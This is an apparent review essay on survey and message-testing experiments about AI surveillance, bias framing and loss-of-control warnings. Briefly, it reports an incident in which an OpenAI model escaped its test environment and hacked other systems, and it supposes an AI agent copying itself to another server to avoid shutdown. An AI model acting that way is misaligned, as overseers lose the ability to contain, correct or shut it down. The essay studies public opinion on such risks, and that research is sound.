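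Chen and Zhan expected warnings to have more effect on more intrusive tools, and warnings did have more effect on phone surveillance than on cameras. But location tracking lost slightly more support than monitoring of phone use, although it is less intrusive. The difference is small enough to be chance, but Chen and Zhan suggest that the warning brought back bad memories of travel restrictions during the pandemic. If they are right, warnings are most effective when they remind people of something that has happened to them.

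The repression warning lowered support slightly more than the monitoring warning. Chen and Zhan attribute this to Chinese citizens being used to monitoring and knowing less about how the state turns surveillance on individuals. Another possible explanation is the questionnaire's wording, which described every tool to all respondents, including the control group, as a way of monitoring citizens. The control group had therefore received a mild version of the monitoring warning before answering, which would shrink that warning's measured effect.

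Fear of the authorities could also have distorted the answers. To check, Chen and Zhan measured how much more often each person dodged political questions than harmless ones. The results changed little when they adjusted for this. The samples were young, with average ages of about 31 and 30, so the experiment provides little evidence about older Chinese people.

### Watching everyone and watching you

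In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka (2025) tested whether people's responses to surveillance depend on who is being watched. In June and July 2023, they gave 4,507 people in mainland China a story about an ordinary fictional character, Xiao Zhang. In one version, Xiao Zhang discovers that the authorities are recording his or her own mobile payments, journeys and chats. In another, a friend explains that cameras in stations and on roads capture everybody's face and movements. A third version doesn't mention surveillance. Guo and Kostka combined these with three versions of a passage on censorship, which made nine groups of about 500 people.

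Respondents rated their understanding, acceptance, satisfaction and support from 1 to 5, once as if they were Xiao Zhang and once for the government's real digital policies. Judging by the size of the standard errors, Guo and Kostka added the four ratings into a score from 4 to 20. Personal surveillance lowered the score for Xiao Zhang's situation by 0.53, about 3% of the full range, and general surveillance lowered it by 0.25, about 2%.

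The effects on views of real policy were less than half as large, at 0.24 for personal surveillance and a statistically insignificant 0.11 for general surveillance. Guo and Kostka suspect that some people hid their opinion of the government, or told themselves that surveillance was aimed at others. A simpler possibility is that a story about an invented person mostly changes what readers think of that person's situation. Either way, the small effects on views of real policy are the better guide to how warnings affect political opinion.

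Guo and Kostka also interviewed 64 people in spring 2023. Many said they barely noticed street cameras or did not mind them, while one was disgusted that the messaging app WeChat monitored private conversations. Chen and Zhan's ratings show a similar gap between cameras and phones. AP-NORC's *Opposition to U.S. government surveillance grows* (2021) found a similar pattern in the United States, where most people supported cameras in public places but fewer than three in ten accepted warrantless government analysis of internet activity and communications.

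The warnings reduced feelings of happiness and security more than they increased fear or anger. Guo and Kostka estimate that 40% to 80% of the effect on attitudes came from the loss of good feelings, and only 3% to 10% from the rise in bad ones. They randomised the stories but not the feelings, so it is uncertain which changed first, feelings or attitudes. Someone who decides that she dislikes surveillance may feel less secure as a result. But the pattern makes sense in a country where official messages present surveillance as protection, because a warning there can change attitudes by weakening that reassurance, even if it frightens no one.

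Combining warnings added little to their effect. People who read about both surveillance and censorship reacted no more strongly, on average, than people who read about only one. Similarly, in Chen and Zhan's experiment, adding the monitoring warning to the repression warning made a clear difference only for location tracking.

The sample was far from typical of China. In *Appendices for Knowing is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka report that 62% had a university education, compared with 18% of the population, and 25% belonged to the Communist Party, compared with 7%. It is hard to say how this affects the results. Educated people may already know more about surveillance and so learn less from a warning, but they may also be more willing to object.

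### Do these warnings work in democracies?

They probably do, although the evidence is thinner. For *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, Karpa and Rochlitz (2024) ran one experiment in Russia and four more, with 1,000 people each, in Estonia, Germany, the United States and Turkey. They described a digital system that would make the bureaucracy more efficient but also had some powers to punish people. In the Russian control group, 70.1% approved of it. According to Guo and Kostka's summary, learning how a government might misuse such tools reduced support in Russia, Germany, Turkey and the United States. The summary doesn't list Estonia, where the warning may have had less effect.

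Guo and Kostka cite a 2022 study of facial recognition in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States by Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel. Privacy concerns reduced acceptance of the technology more among people who felt personally affected than among people who thought it targeted others. This agrees with the Xiao Zhang experiment, but the study linked attitudes people already held, so it can't show what a warning would do.

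None of these studies separates AI from digital surveillance in general. *AI Eyes on the Road* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Its online survey drew 720 responses from China, Europe and the United States, and each person rated three ways of policing traffic: human operators watching camera footage, AI analysing the same footage, and AI that also puts offenders' faces and names on roadside screens. People in all three regions liked the human operators best and the public shaming least, though Chinese respondents accepted the AI versions more readily than the others did.

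The cameras and the storage of footage were the same throughout, so the preference for human operators over plain AI analysis is a reaction to the AI. The size of this reaction is less certain because everyone saw all three systems side by side, which invites comparison, and some participants joined through other participants rather than random selection. Wang and colleagues gave no warning about what could go wrong, so their survey suggests that simply mentioning AI can make surveillance less acceptable.

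Americans may learn less from a warning than Chinese respondents did. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a June survey of 1,003 US adult citizens, found that 72% were already concerned that the government could use surveillance powers to target political opponents or suppress dissent. A warning is unlikely to surprise many of these people, but it can still lead them to give the danger more weight.

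### An experiment that asks about regulation

Researchers at the University of Texas have designed an experiment that fits the question better, because it asks people whether they support new regulation of AI surveillance and whether they would take political action to get it. A control group reads nothing. Seven other groups each read one short paragraph:

- Human rights: AI surveillance may break international agreements on privacy.
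- Mission creep: governments introduce surveillance for emergencies and then use it routinely.
- Security: AI surveillance can make cities and borders safer.
- China: Chinese companies supply the technology to 63 countries, including the United States, and might use it to further Beijing's goals.
- Dissidents: the authorities can use it to identify protesters and harass journalists.
- Unreliability and discrimination: facial recognition produces more false matches for women and minorities.
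- Innovation: heavy regulation could stop useful technology from being developed.

The researchers planned to try this out on students and then survey national samples in the United States and the United Kingdom. No results seem to have been published.

The design would compare a surveillance message (about dissidents) with a discrimination message (about unreliability) on the same outcome, which none of the experiments in China did. It has no paragraph on loss of control. It would also need a very large sample to rank the warnings. A sample of 4,000 would put 500 people in each group, enough to distinguish a message that works well from one that has no effect, but not a warning that raises support by 5 points from one that raises it by 8. The China paragraph would be the hardest to interpret, since a reader could want rules against Chinese suppliers without objecting to anything her own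 police do.

### Why a public-safety message pushes the other way

A safety message can make people give more weight to crime and less to privacy, without changing what they believe about either. It can also reassure them that the cameras are meant for other people. Ziller and Helbling, cited by Guo and Kostka, found in an experiment in four European democracies that support for extensive state surveillance was higher when it targeted potential criminals. With the Xiao Zhang story, by contrast, readers found surveillance less acceptable once they imagined being the target.

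Chen and Zhan's experiment can't show how much a safety message adds, because everyone in it read about the benefits. But that choice makes their results more realistic. The warnings lowered support even though people had just read the government's side of the argument.

YouGov's June 2026 survey gives a rough idea of how much a safety argument can increase support for surveillance in the United States. When asked about collecting and analysing Americans' phone and internet data, 20% said it was justified as a way to fight terrorism and crime, while 59% called it an unnecessary intrusion. But 34% said they would sacrifice more privacy if it resulted in less crime and terrorism, and 38% said they wouldn't. Since this second question asked people to assume that giving up privacy works, some opponents of mass data collection seem to doubt its usefulness more than they object to it in principle.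 The two questions also differ in other ways, so the gap between the results doesn't isolate the argument's effect.

Answers shift even more when the question names who is being monitored. In the same survey, 75% found it acceptable for the government to monitor the online activity of suspected terrorists, but only 34% found it acceptable to monitor people who attend protests, and 24% to monitor US citizens. A government may describe a programme as watching terrorists while a campaign group describes the same programme as watching citizens.

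Fewer Americans now accept giving up rights or privacy for safety. PBS's *Democrats and Republicans are skeptical of U.S. espionage, says AP-NORC poll* reported that 48% of Americans in 2023 thought it necessary to sacrifice rights and freedoms to prevent terrorism, down from 54% in 2021 and nearly two-thirds in 2011. The decline appears to have continued. In an earlier edition of the YouGov survey, *Privacy and Govt. Surveillance*, 42% said they would give up more privacy to reduce crime and terrorism, 8 points more than in June 2026.

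Fading memories of the September 2001 attacks are an obvious explanation, but which party is in power may also matter. In 2021, under a Democratic president, AP-NORC found that 74% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats opposed government monitoring of domestic phone calls without a warrant. In 2025, under a Republican president, YouGov's *What Americans think about privacy* found that majorities of Republicans accepted government monitoring of the online activity of journalists, politicians and several other groups, while fewer Democrats did. The questions differed, but the pattern suggests that people object more to state surveillance when the other party controls it.

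### State surveillance worries more people than would ban it

Although 72% of Americans in YouGov's June survey were concerned about political abuse of surveillance, only 43% supported banning police from using facial recognition. Another 35% opposed a ban and 22% weren't sure. Milder rules did much better:

| Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency about when and how government uses AI in decisions | 81% | 7% |
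| Online platforms must tell users when agencies request their data | 79% | 9% |
| A "digital privacy bill of rights" | 77% | 7% |
| Ban on facial recognition by law enforcement | 43% | 35% |

Transparency is easy to support because respondents give up nothing they value. A ban would mean losing any help facial recognition gives in catching criminals, which many people want to keep. When YouGov asked about the government using facial recognition to monitor a citizen's face in public, 52% said it was acceptable only if the person was under investigation for a crime, 26% said it was never acceptable and 9% said it always was. The most common position is therefore conditional, close to a warrant requirement. Opinion on AI surveillance looks similar. In a memo by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, 54% called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous.

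The 43% figure may overstate how many people want a complete ban. Respondents who answered "never acceptable" or "not sure" to the question about faces make up only 39% of the sample. Even if all of them supported the ban, at least 4% of respondents would ban police facial recognition while accepting its use by the government in some circumstances. The real share is surely larger, and these people might be satisfied with a warrant rule. The ban question also came last among those YouGov published, after questions about suppressing dissent and about keeping quiet online for fear of monitoring. If Americans respond to such prompts as Chinese respondents did, the earlier questions would have raised support for the ban.

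For a campaigner, the gap between 72% and 43% matters more than any of the effects measured in China. Most Americans already think state surveillance is dangerous. It is harder to persuade them that a ban is better than requiring a warrant, and none of these experiments tested a message that tries to do that.

### Companies as watchers and as shields

Corporate surveillance gets less attention than state surveillance in this research, and poll questions often present companies as a possible defence against the government. In YouGov's June survey, 62% said that technology companies had a greater obligation to protect customers' data than to cooperate with the government against terrorism and crime, and 20% said the opposite. Support for sharing data varied by agency. 35% thought companies should always or usually hand over data requested by the FBI and 16% said they never should, compared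 with 27% and 31% for Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

Voters are nonetheless increasingly suspicious of tech companies. In a June 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52% saw Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future and 47% saw big government as the greater threat. In 2019, 58% had chosen big government and 35% Big Tech.

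Despite its title, the article is weak evidence about surveillance. The poll question was about threats to the country's future, and a voter who chose Big Tech could have been thinking of jobs, data centres or the wealth of a few executives. When Fox News asked voters to describe AI in their own words, only about 2% mentioned privacy. Voters in the first poll also had to choose between threats, so the fall in the government's share doesn't show that they are less worried about the government than before. In the YouGov survey the same week, 48% thought the government went too far in collecting phone and internet data, and 8% thought it didn't go far enough.

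The experiments in China were all about the state. A message about companies might work differently, because people choose to use many of the products that track them, and they get something in return. They can also stop using an app more easily than they can avoid a police camera.

### Bias messages teach people about bias

The largest set of tests on discrimination messages is FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). FrameWorks is an American nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues. Of the study's 8,255 participants, 7,867 took part in three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. Much of that fieldwork took place before or just after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so the participants had probably seen less of AI than the public has now.

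The experiments tested 32 messages, each on roughly 225 people, against control groups that read nothing. Respondents then said how far they agreed with various statements, which FrameWorks Institute combined into scores from 0 to 100. It reports changes as a percentage of the control group's score:

- Two "garbage in, garbage out" messages explained that AI trained on biased data gives biased results, which hurt Black, Brown and low-income communities most. Belief that AI is unbiased fell by about 3%, and agreement that biased AI causes harm rose by between 3% and 7%.
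- A message that AI "amplifies" society's biases reduced the belief that AI is unbiased by 4%. It raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by 3.6%, which was only marginally significant.
- A message that AI "echoes" society's biases raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75%, which could easily be chance. A version that added how much control powerful people have raised it by 6.5%.

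If the control group scored 60, a rise of 6.5% would take the score to about 64. Even that rise may reflect comprehension more than persuasion. People who have just read that biased AI harms Black communities can agree that it can harm racial minorities simply because they were paying attention. FrameWorks also gives figures for only seven of its 32 messages. When researchers compare 32 messages with a control group on several outcomes, a few results will be statistically significant by chance.

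FrameWorks measured support for annual checks of AI products for bias, independent audits of training data, and more money for the Federal Trade Commission to enforce bans on racially biased AI products. In one experiment it also asked about halting the use and development of AI at existing companies until an independent assessment of its ethical impact was complete. It reports no effect of any message on support for these policies. FrameWorks wants to help campaigners and would presumably have publicised a message that raised support for regulation, so probably none clearly did. On the published evidence, bias messages do not raise support for bans or audits.

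The interviews were more encouraging. After hearing the amplification metaphor, participants proposed more government regulation, better training for programmers and notices about biased data. But the interviews had no control group, and people usually suggest solutions after discussing a problem, so the metaphor may not have prompted these proposals.

Messages about bias might not lead people to demand new laws, partly because a biased algorithm doesn't seem to intend harm. In eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, published in 2022, Bigman and co-authors found that people felt less outrage when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, because they saw less prejudice behind it. They were also less likely to hold the company legally liable. FrameWorks describes a similar way of thinking, in which people assume that technology is objective and blame harm on individual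 bad actors, so they see little need to regulate the industry.

Surveillance warnings have an advantage here because they give people someone to blame. Chen and Zhan's messages were about what the state intended to do with the data. The "echo" message also did better when it mentioned powerful people, although with groups this small the difference could be chance. A discrimination message might raise more support if it named a bank that kept using a lending model after learning it was biased. FrameWorks prefers to blame social systems rather than individuals, and its published results don't include such a message.

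FrameWorks also recommends telling people that AI is not conscious. In its interviews and focus groups, this seemed to reassure participants who had worried about an AI takeover, and the conversation moved away from dystopian fears. FrameWorks considers this a success because it sees fear of a takeover as a distraction from bias. But an AI agent wouldn't need to be conscious to copy itself to another server to avoid being shut down, so the statement gives people no good reason to worry less about loss of control. FrameWorks found that examples of discrimination in policing, child welfare and health care also shifted the focus groups' conversation, from AI as an existential threat to preventing harm. Bias messages may therefore draw attention away from loss of control even when they don't mention consciousness. This evidence is weak, though, because the focus groups had only 36 participants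 and no control group, and they also discussed definitions of AI. Participants may also have changed the subject without becoming less worried about loss of control.

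## Do warnings about AI escaping human control persuade people?

Warnings about AI escaping human control persuade some people, at least briefly. They seem to work better when they describe something that has already happened than when they cite an authority. It is much less clear whether they lead anyone to act. Most researchers tested messages about existential risk, or about several harms at once, so few results concern loss of control alone.

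### Why the warnings might fail

The most detailed argument against these warnings comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to demand AI regulation but think talk of extinction is a poor way to get there. When they published in November 2025, prominent people had been warning about AI for almost three years, and no mass movement had formed. They offer three psychological reasons.

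One reason warnings about AI escaping human control may fail to persuade is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to their existing beliefs. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, may get people's attention and then make them look for reasons to dismiss the warning.

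People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months is 512 times as large after three years, but a person who expects the first four months' gain to simply repeat will guess 10 times. Many loss-of-control scenarios involve AI systems that help to build better AI systems, so each advance speeds up the next, and the timetable looks absurd to a reader with no feel for compounding.

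The last reason is that nobody has lived through an AI takeover. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. A parent can easily imagine a child becoming dangerously attached to a chatbot. Films such as *The Terminator* help people picture rogue AI, but Trippenbach and colleagues worry that they make a serious danger look like a film plot.

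They also cite Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement on extinction risk, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. This is weak evidence, because Google scales each chart to its busiest point, which makes a term look negligible beside a more popular one, and because people can worry about extinction without searching for it.

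Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred all three reasons from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

### What their message test found

In a MaxDiff test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, respondents picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also scored well, and had the most consistent scores within a theme. Those about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and respondents tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive.

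Existential risk had the lowest average. Trippenbach and colleagues say in their abstract that it did worst across all demographic groups, but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The test had no surveillance theme. Also, last place in a MaxDiff ranking doesn't mean a message has no effect. Suppose the six themes would raise the share of people who write to their representative by 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 percentage points. The theme in last place would still be worth using. If it lowered the share by 5 points, the ranking would be the same.

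People also may not act on a concern they rank highly. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The ranking also fits poorly with the idea that people avoid messages about death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are about mass death too, and they did better than messages about inequality. In the focus groups, discussions of the children theme repeatedly turned to real suicides. If reminders of death were the main problem, both themes should have done poorly. Whether people have personal reference points for a theme explains the results better, since people have seen pictures of Hiroshima and most know a child.

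Fear doesn't generally seem to make warnings less persuasive. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation that tested emotional appeals about existential risk on 1,200 Americans. Fear and the credibility of the message mattered most for raising perceived risk. Convincing people that regulation would work seemed even more important for winning their support for it, and a message that only warns that everyone will die doesn't address this.

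### Can a distant danger feel personal?

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a way to give people the personal reference points they lack. Their AI system asks people about their lives, then helps them write a story in which a distant risk has come true for them. They ran two experiments, neither of which covered AI risk. One, with 1,007 Americans, was about cuts to science funding, and participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist. The other, with 894 participants, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives.

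Some participants instead read a ready-made story on the same issue, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Ready-made story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
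| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Support for policies against it | Ready-made story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Support for policies against it | Unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

An effect of 0.54 puts the average participant ahead of about 70% of the people who read the ready-made story. Both risks came to feel closer by about the same amount, but only the satellite story clearly changed what people wanted the government to do. Making a danger feel personal is evidently not always enough to change people's policy views.

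Ashkinaze and colleagues think that satellite security is less polarising than science funding, which left more room for persuasion. They also replaced the first experiment's two policy questions with seven sliders meant to be more sensitive, which may explain some of the difference. Loss of control probably resembles the satellite attack more than the funding cuts, because it is unfamiliar to most people. In both experiments, the estimated effects were larger among participants who knew less about the subject.

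One poll shows that the danger is still abstract for many voters. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, in which 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Only about 2% did both, since 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. So roughly 7% of the people who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who did.

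According to these figures, which are imprecise because of rounding, people who expect AI to end humanity are barely more likely than others to treat it as a top political issue. Convincing many more voters that extinction is likely might therefore have little effect on how they vote. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical to people until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly.

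### Famous names or a real incident

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests of a script in favour of AI safety rules with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants in a dial test turn a dial up or down as they listen to show their reactions. The results are in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

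The first version, in late July, argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident that summer, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

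This is the best evidence that a loss-of-control message can win over sceptics, but it comes from focus group research with no control group, and the incident was not the only change to the script. Engagious also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants had not believed about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. The new script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Speakers who raise the audience's main objection first may well seem more trustworthy, so this admission could have contributed to the effect. The summary reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no dial scores.

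The script also combined the loss-of-control warning with other concerns. It began with present problems, including jobs, harm to children and privacy, before introducing the incident. Its list of future dangers included people using AI to cause catastrophes or control others, as well as AI threatening humans by itself. Comparing the groups can't show whether the incident would have had the same effect on people who had not just heard about present harms.

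The August result fits Trippenbach and colleagues' view that people needed a reference point, which a real incident provided. But they concluded that campaigners should talk about other harms instead, whereas Engagious found a way to make loss of control believable. Trippenbach and colleagues could not have tested this because the incident happened after their paper came out.

An older poll also found that appeals to authority do badly. In 2024, the research group AI Impacts gave several hundred Americans one of eleven short texts and asked, before and after, how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. Ten were arguments for the danger, and one was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that the argument from expert opinion did worst of all at raising people's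 estimates.

A reader's comment on the results offers a good explanation. The argument was that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, for example 5%. Before they read anything, respondents gave a mean estimate of 24% and a median of 11%, so many of them were learning that experts were less worried than they were. Conservatives' distrust of company leaders is a separate problem, but in both cases the speaker relied on who was worried rather than on what might happen.

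In the poll, the arguments that did best were about human processes getting out of hand, such as the speed of change or people using catastrophic tools. Arguments about AI systems as dangerous new agents ranked lower. This is slight evidence against the persuasiveness of loss-of-control messages, and against the idea that people can't respond to arguments about speed. The data are too noisy to support much more, since respondents found the music argument more compelling than most of the real ones.

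### How far one message moves people

Most people don't change their estimate of the danger after a single message. In the main round of the AI Impacts poll, with 500 respondents, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise for the real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points. If people had changed their estimates at random, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 would have occurred about 6% of the time.

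Counterarguments had a much bigger effect. In its small first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. Few of the other studies included counterarguments, so they probably overstate how much a warning would persuade people in a public debate.

After the talk at Harvard, the average estimate of existential risk was 56.9%, up from 50.5% before it, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the result look much stronger, but respondents chose from broad ranges, so a few people changing their answers could move the median a long way.

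*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also breaks down the changes by how much people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it. The talk may have given newcomers arguments they had not heard before. However, the survey had no control group, and Nate Soares, who gave the talk, is one of the paper's two authors. Respondents may also have given the answer they thought he wanted.

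Results depend heavily on how researchers measure change. In a small pilot by Wilson, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79% said their concern had increased and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. AI Impacts instead measured estimates before and after, and only 20% went up. Different texts may explain part of this gap, but people who have just read a warning find it easy to say that it affected them, and those who were already very concerned may say so just to show that they agree.

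Random assignment avoids most of these problems, and headlines about existential risk still raised concern about it in randomized experiments by Hoes and Gilardi. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier paper published in 2021, found a small effect from a single sentence telling Americans that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 55% among those who read the sentence and 58% among those who didn't. Adding pictures of menacing film robots made no difference, so Trippenbach and colleagues may have worried too much about the influence of Hollywood films. In the August focus groups, participants brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* themselves, and Engagious thought the films gave them a familiar reference point.

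### A longer article about several risks

Researchers at Georgia State University tested a fuller message in May 2024, on a sample matched to the US population. After exclusions, the sample included 877 people who had read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI, 829 who had read one of similar length on its benefits, and a control group of 1,330 who had read only a short definition.

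The risks article covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. It warned of serious errors by AI systems, harm from unfeeling robots, increased personal surveillance, and students who never learn to write and spend more time with devices than with teachers. The warning about robots is the closest of these to loss of control, but a robot can hurt someone without resisting its operators. The experiment therefore tested a mixture of present and future harms, including surveillance. The table shows how much each article changed the average answer on a seven-point scale, compared with the control group.

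| Opinion | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| The benefits of AI outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Federal regulation of AI is important | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

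The warning had at least twice as much effect as the good news on every question. (The second and third rows are identical in the published paper, which may be a misprint.) These changes are far bigger than the 3 points from a single sentence in the 2021 experiment. The article was longer and gave readers several reasons to worry, so someone who didn't care about robots might still care about surveillance or schools.

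Support for regulation changed least of the four main outcomes, rising by 0.21, the equivalent of 21 people in every 100 moving one step up the scale. Many Americans already favour strong rules, which leaves little room for a message to increase support. In a June 2026 poll by an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, reported in AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Engagious' July participants also supported all six policies it described, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. People may not need to be persuaded that AI might escape control to support rules against it.

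The exact effect sizes are doubtful because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They couldn't apply this filter to the control group, which had no article to read. The people left in the two reading groups were probably more patient than the average person in the control group, so the groups may have differed in more than what they had read.

### "Losing control" can mean something else

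*Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* is a 2026 account by a volunteer who canvassed in New York for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who favours AI safety laws. The volunteer, who had about 160 hours of canvassing experience, told voters that we could lose control of AI and that the companies building it don't understand how it works. About 90% of the voters had the full conversation, which the volunteer had never seen with any other issue. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from one city. The voters had already shown interest by stopping to read a campaign flyer, and the judgement of how persuasive the conversations were was the volunteer's own.

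A commenter doubted that the voters and the volunteer meant the same thing by "we are losing control of AI." Most hostility to AI is about companies, governments and employers using it, and ordinary people have no control over any of them. A voter who says the phrase may be complaining about how her employer uses AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups make this reading plausible. Highly educated, politically active participants who were worried about their jobs spoke of AI as part of a wider loss of control. They talked about exploitation and about rich technology executives who care only about money, not about machines that resist shutdown. People who have never considered rogue AI can therefore agree with the phrase, and a campaigner or pollster would have to ask what they took it to mean.

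### From opinions to signatures

Very few people who say they will act on AI go on to do it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) measured this with real Change.org petitions, in an experiment with 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Its messages were about the economic effects of AI and automation, not surveillance or loss of control, so it is useful here mainly as a model for testing whether people act.

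Participants read one of three statements by a fictional politician, or none. The politician promised higher productivity and new jobs in the optimistic statement, warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions in the pessimistic one, and did both in the balanced one. Those who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, gave their reasons, and chose which of three petitions they would sign, if any. The table shows the effects in percentage points, compared with reading no statement.

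| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic warning changed what people wanted from politicians but had no clear effect in either direction on their willingness to sign. Battiston and colleagues conclude that turning AI into a political issue reduces mobilisation, but only the optimistic and balanced statements clearly did so.

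Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did when they got the link at the end of the survey. Trippenbach and colleagues asked their respondents which messages would make them most likely to act. If people predict their own behaviour this badly, the ranking of jobs, children and existential risk may not match what would get them to sign.

The effects on opinion did not last either. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in the policies they wanted. A US presidential election and the collapse of the German government happened in between, and most people had probably forgotten the statement. A campaign that repeated its message for months might have a more lasting effect.

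Even in this experiment, Battiston and colleagues could not tell which statement produced the most real signatures, because they could not match the signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read. A test of loss-of-control warnings would need to make that link. It would also need about 5,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference if 3% of people sign without a warning and 4% sign after reading one. That is around twice as many people as read each statement in this experiment.

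## Does worry about losing control of AI crowd out worry about present harms?

Worry about losing control of AI probably doesn't crowd out worry about present harms within one person's mind. In the main experiments on the question, headlines about AI catastrophe left people's views of present harms roughly unchanged or made them slightly more negative. But many critics who call talk of extinction a distraction mean that it takes up newspaper space, legislators' time and funders' money. There is far less evidence about that, though studies of other risks suggest that attention is easier to crowd out than worry.

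### What the critics claim

In June 2023, shortly after the statement on extinction risk, *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about extinction and likened them to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. They added that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, made a similar case that year in the *Scientific American* article "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype".

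*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) collects several versions of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. David Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks companies use such talk to look safety-minded, which takes pressure off them to fix the harms they already cause. He also thinks politicians use it to cover up their failures on present problems. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, sees it as a diversion by some of the people who put money into AI companies.

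These arguments are partly about motives, and a self-serving warning can still be true. The critics also disagree about who gets distracted. A newspaper might stop covering facial recognition while its readers worry about it as much as before. In Thorstad's version, the public could stay just as worried about present harms, because a company gains when ministers spend a summit on superintelligence instead of biased hiring software.

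In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*'s editors, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since good regulation has to deal with both. He mainly objects that the editors ignored a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He uses the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in every 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from AI that threatens the whole species. Dismissing the danger therefore requires a much stronger case than continuing to discuss it.

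Price's argument explains why extinction might deserve attention, but not whether that attention takes anything away from other causes. He accepts that time and money are limited, and his rule could even justify diverting some of both from present harms. Only measurement can show whether warnings about extinction actually have that effect.

### Is there only so much worry to go around?

According to the "finite pool of worry" theory, people can manage only a limited amount of worry, so when one threat worries them more, others worry them less. The psychologist Elke Weber developed the theory in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls.

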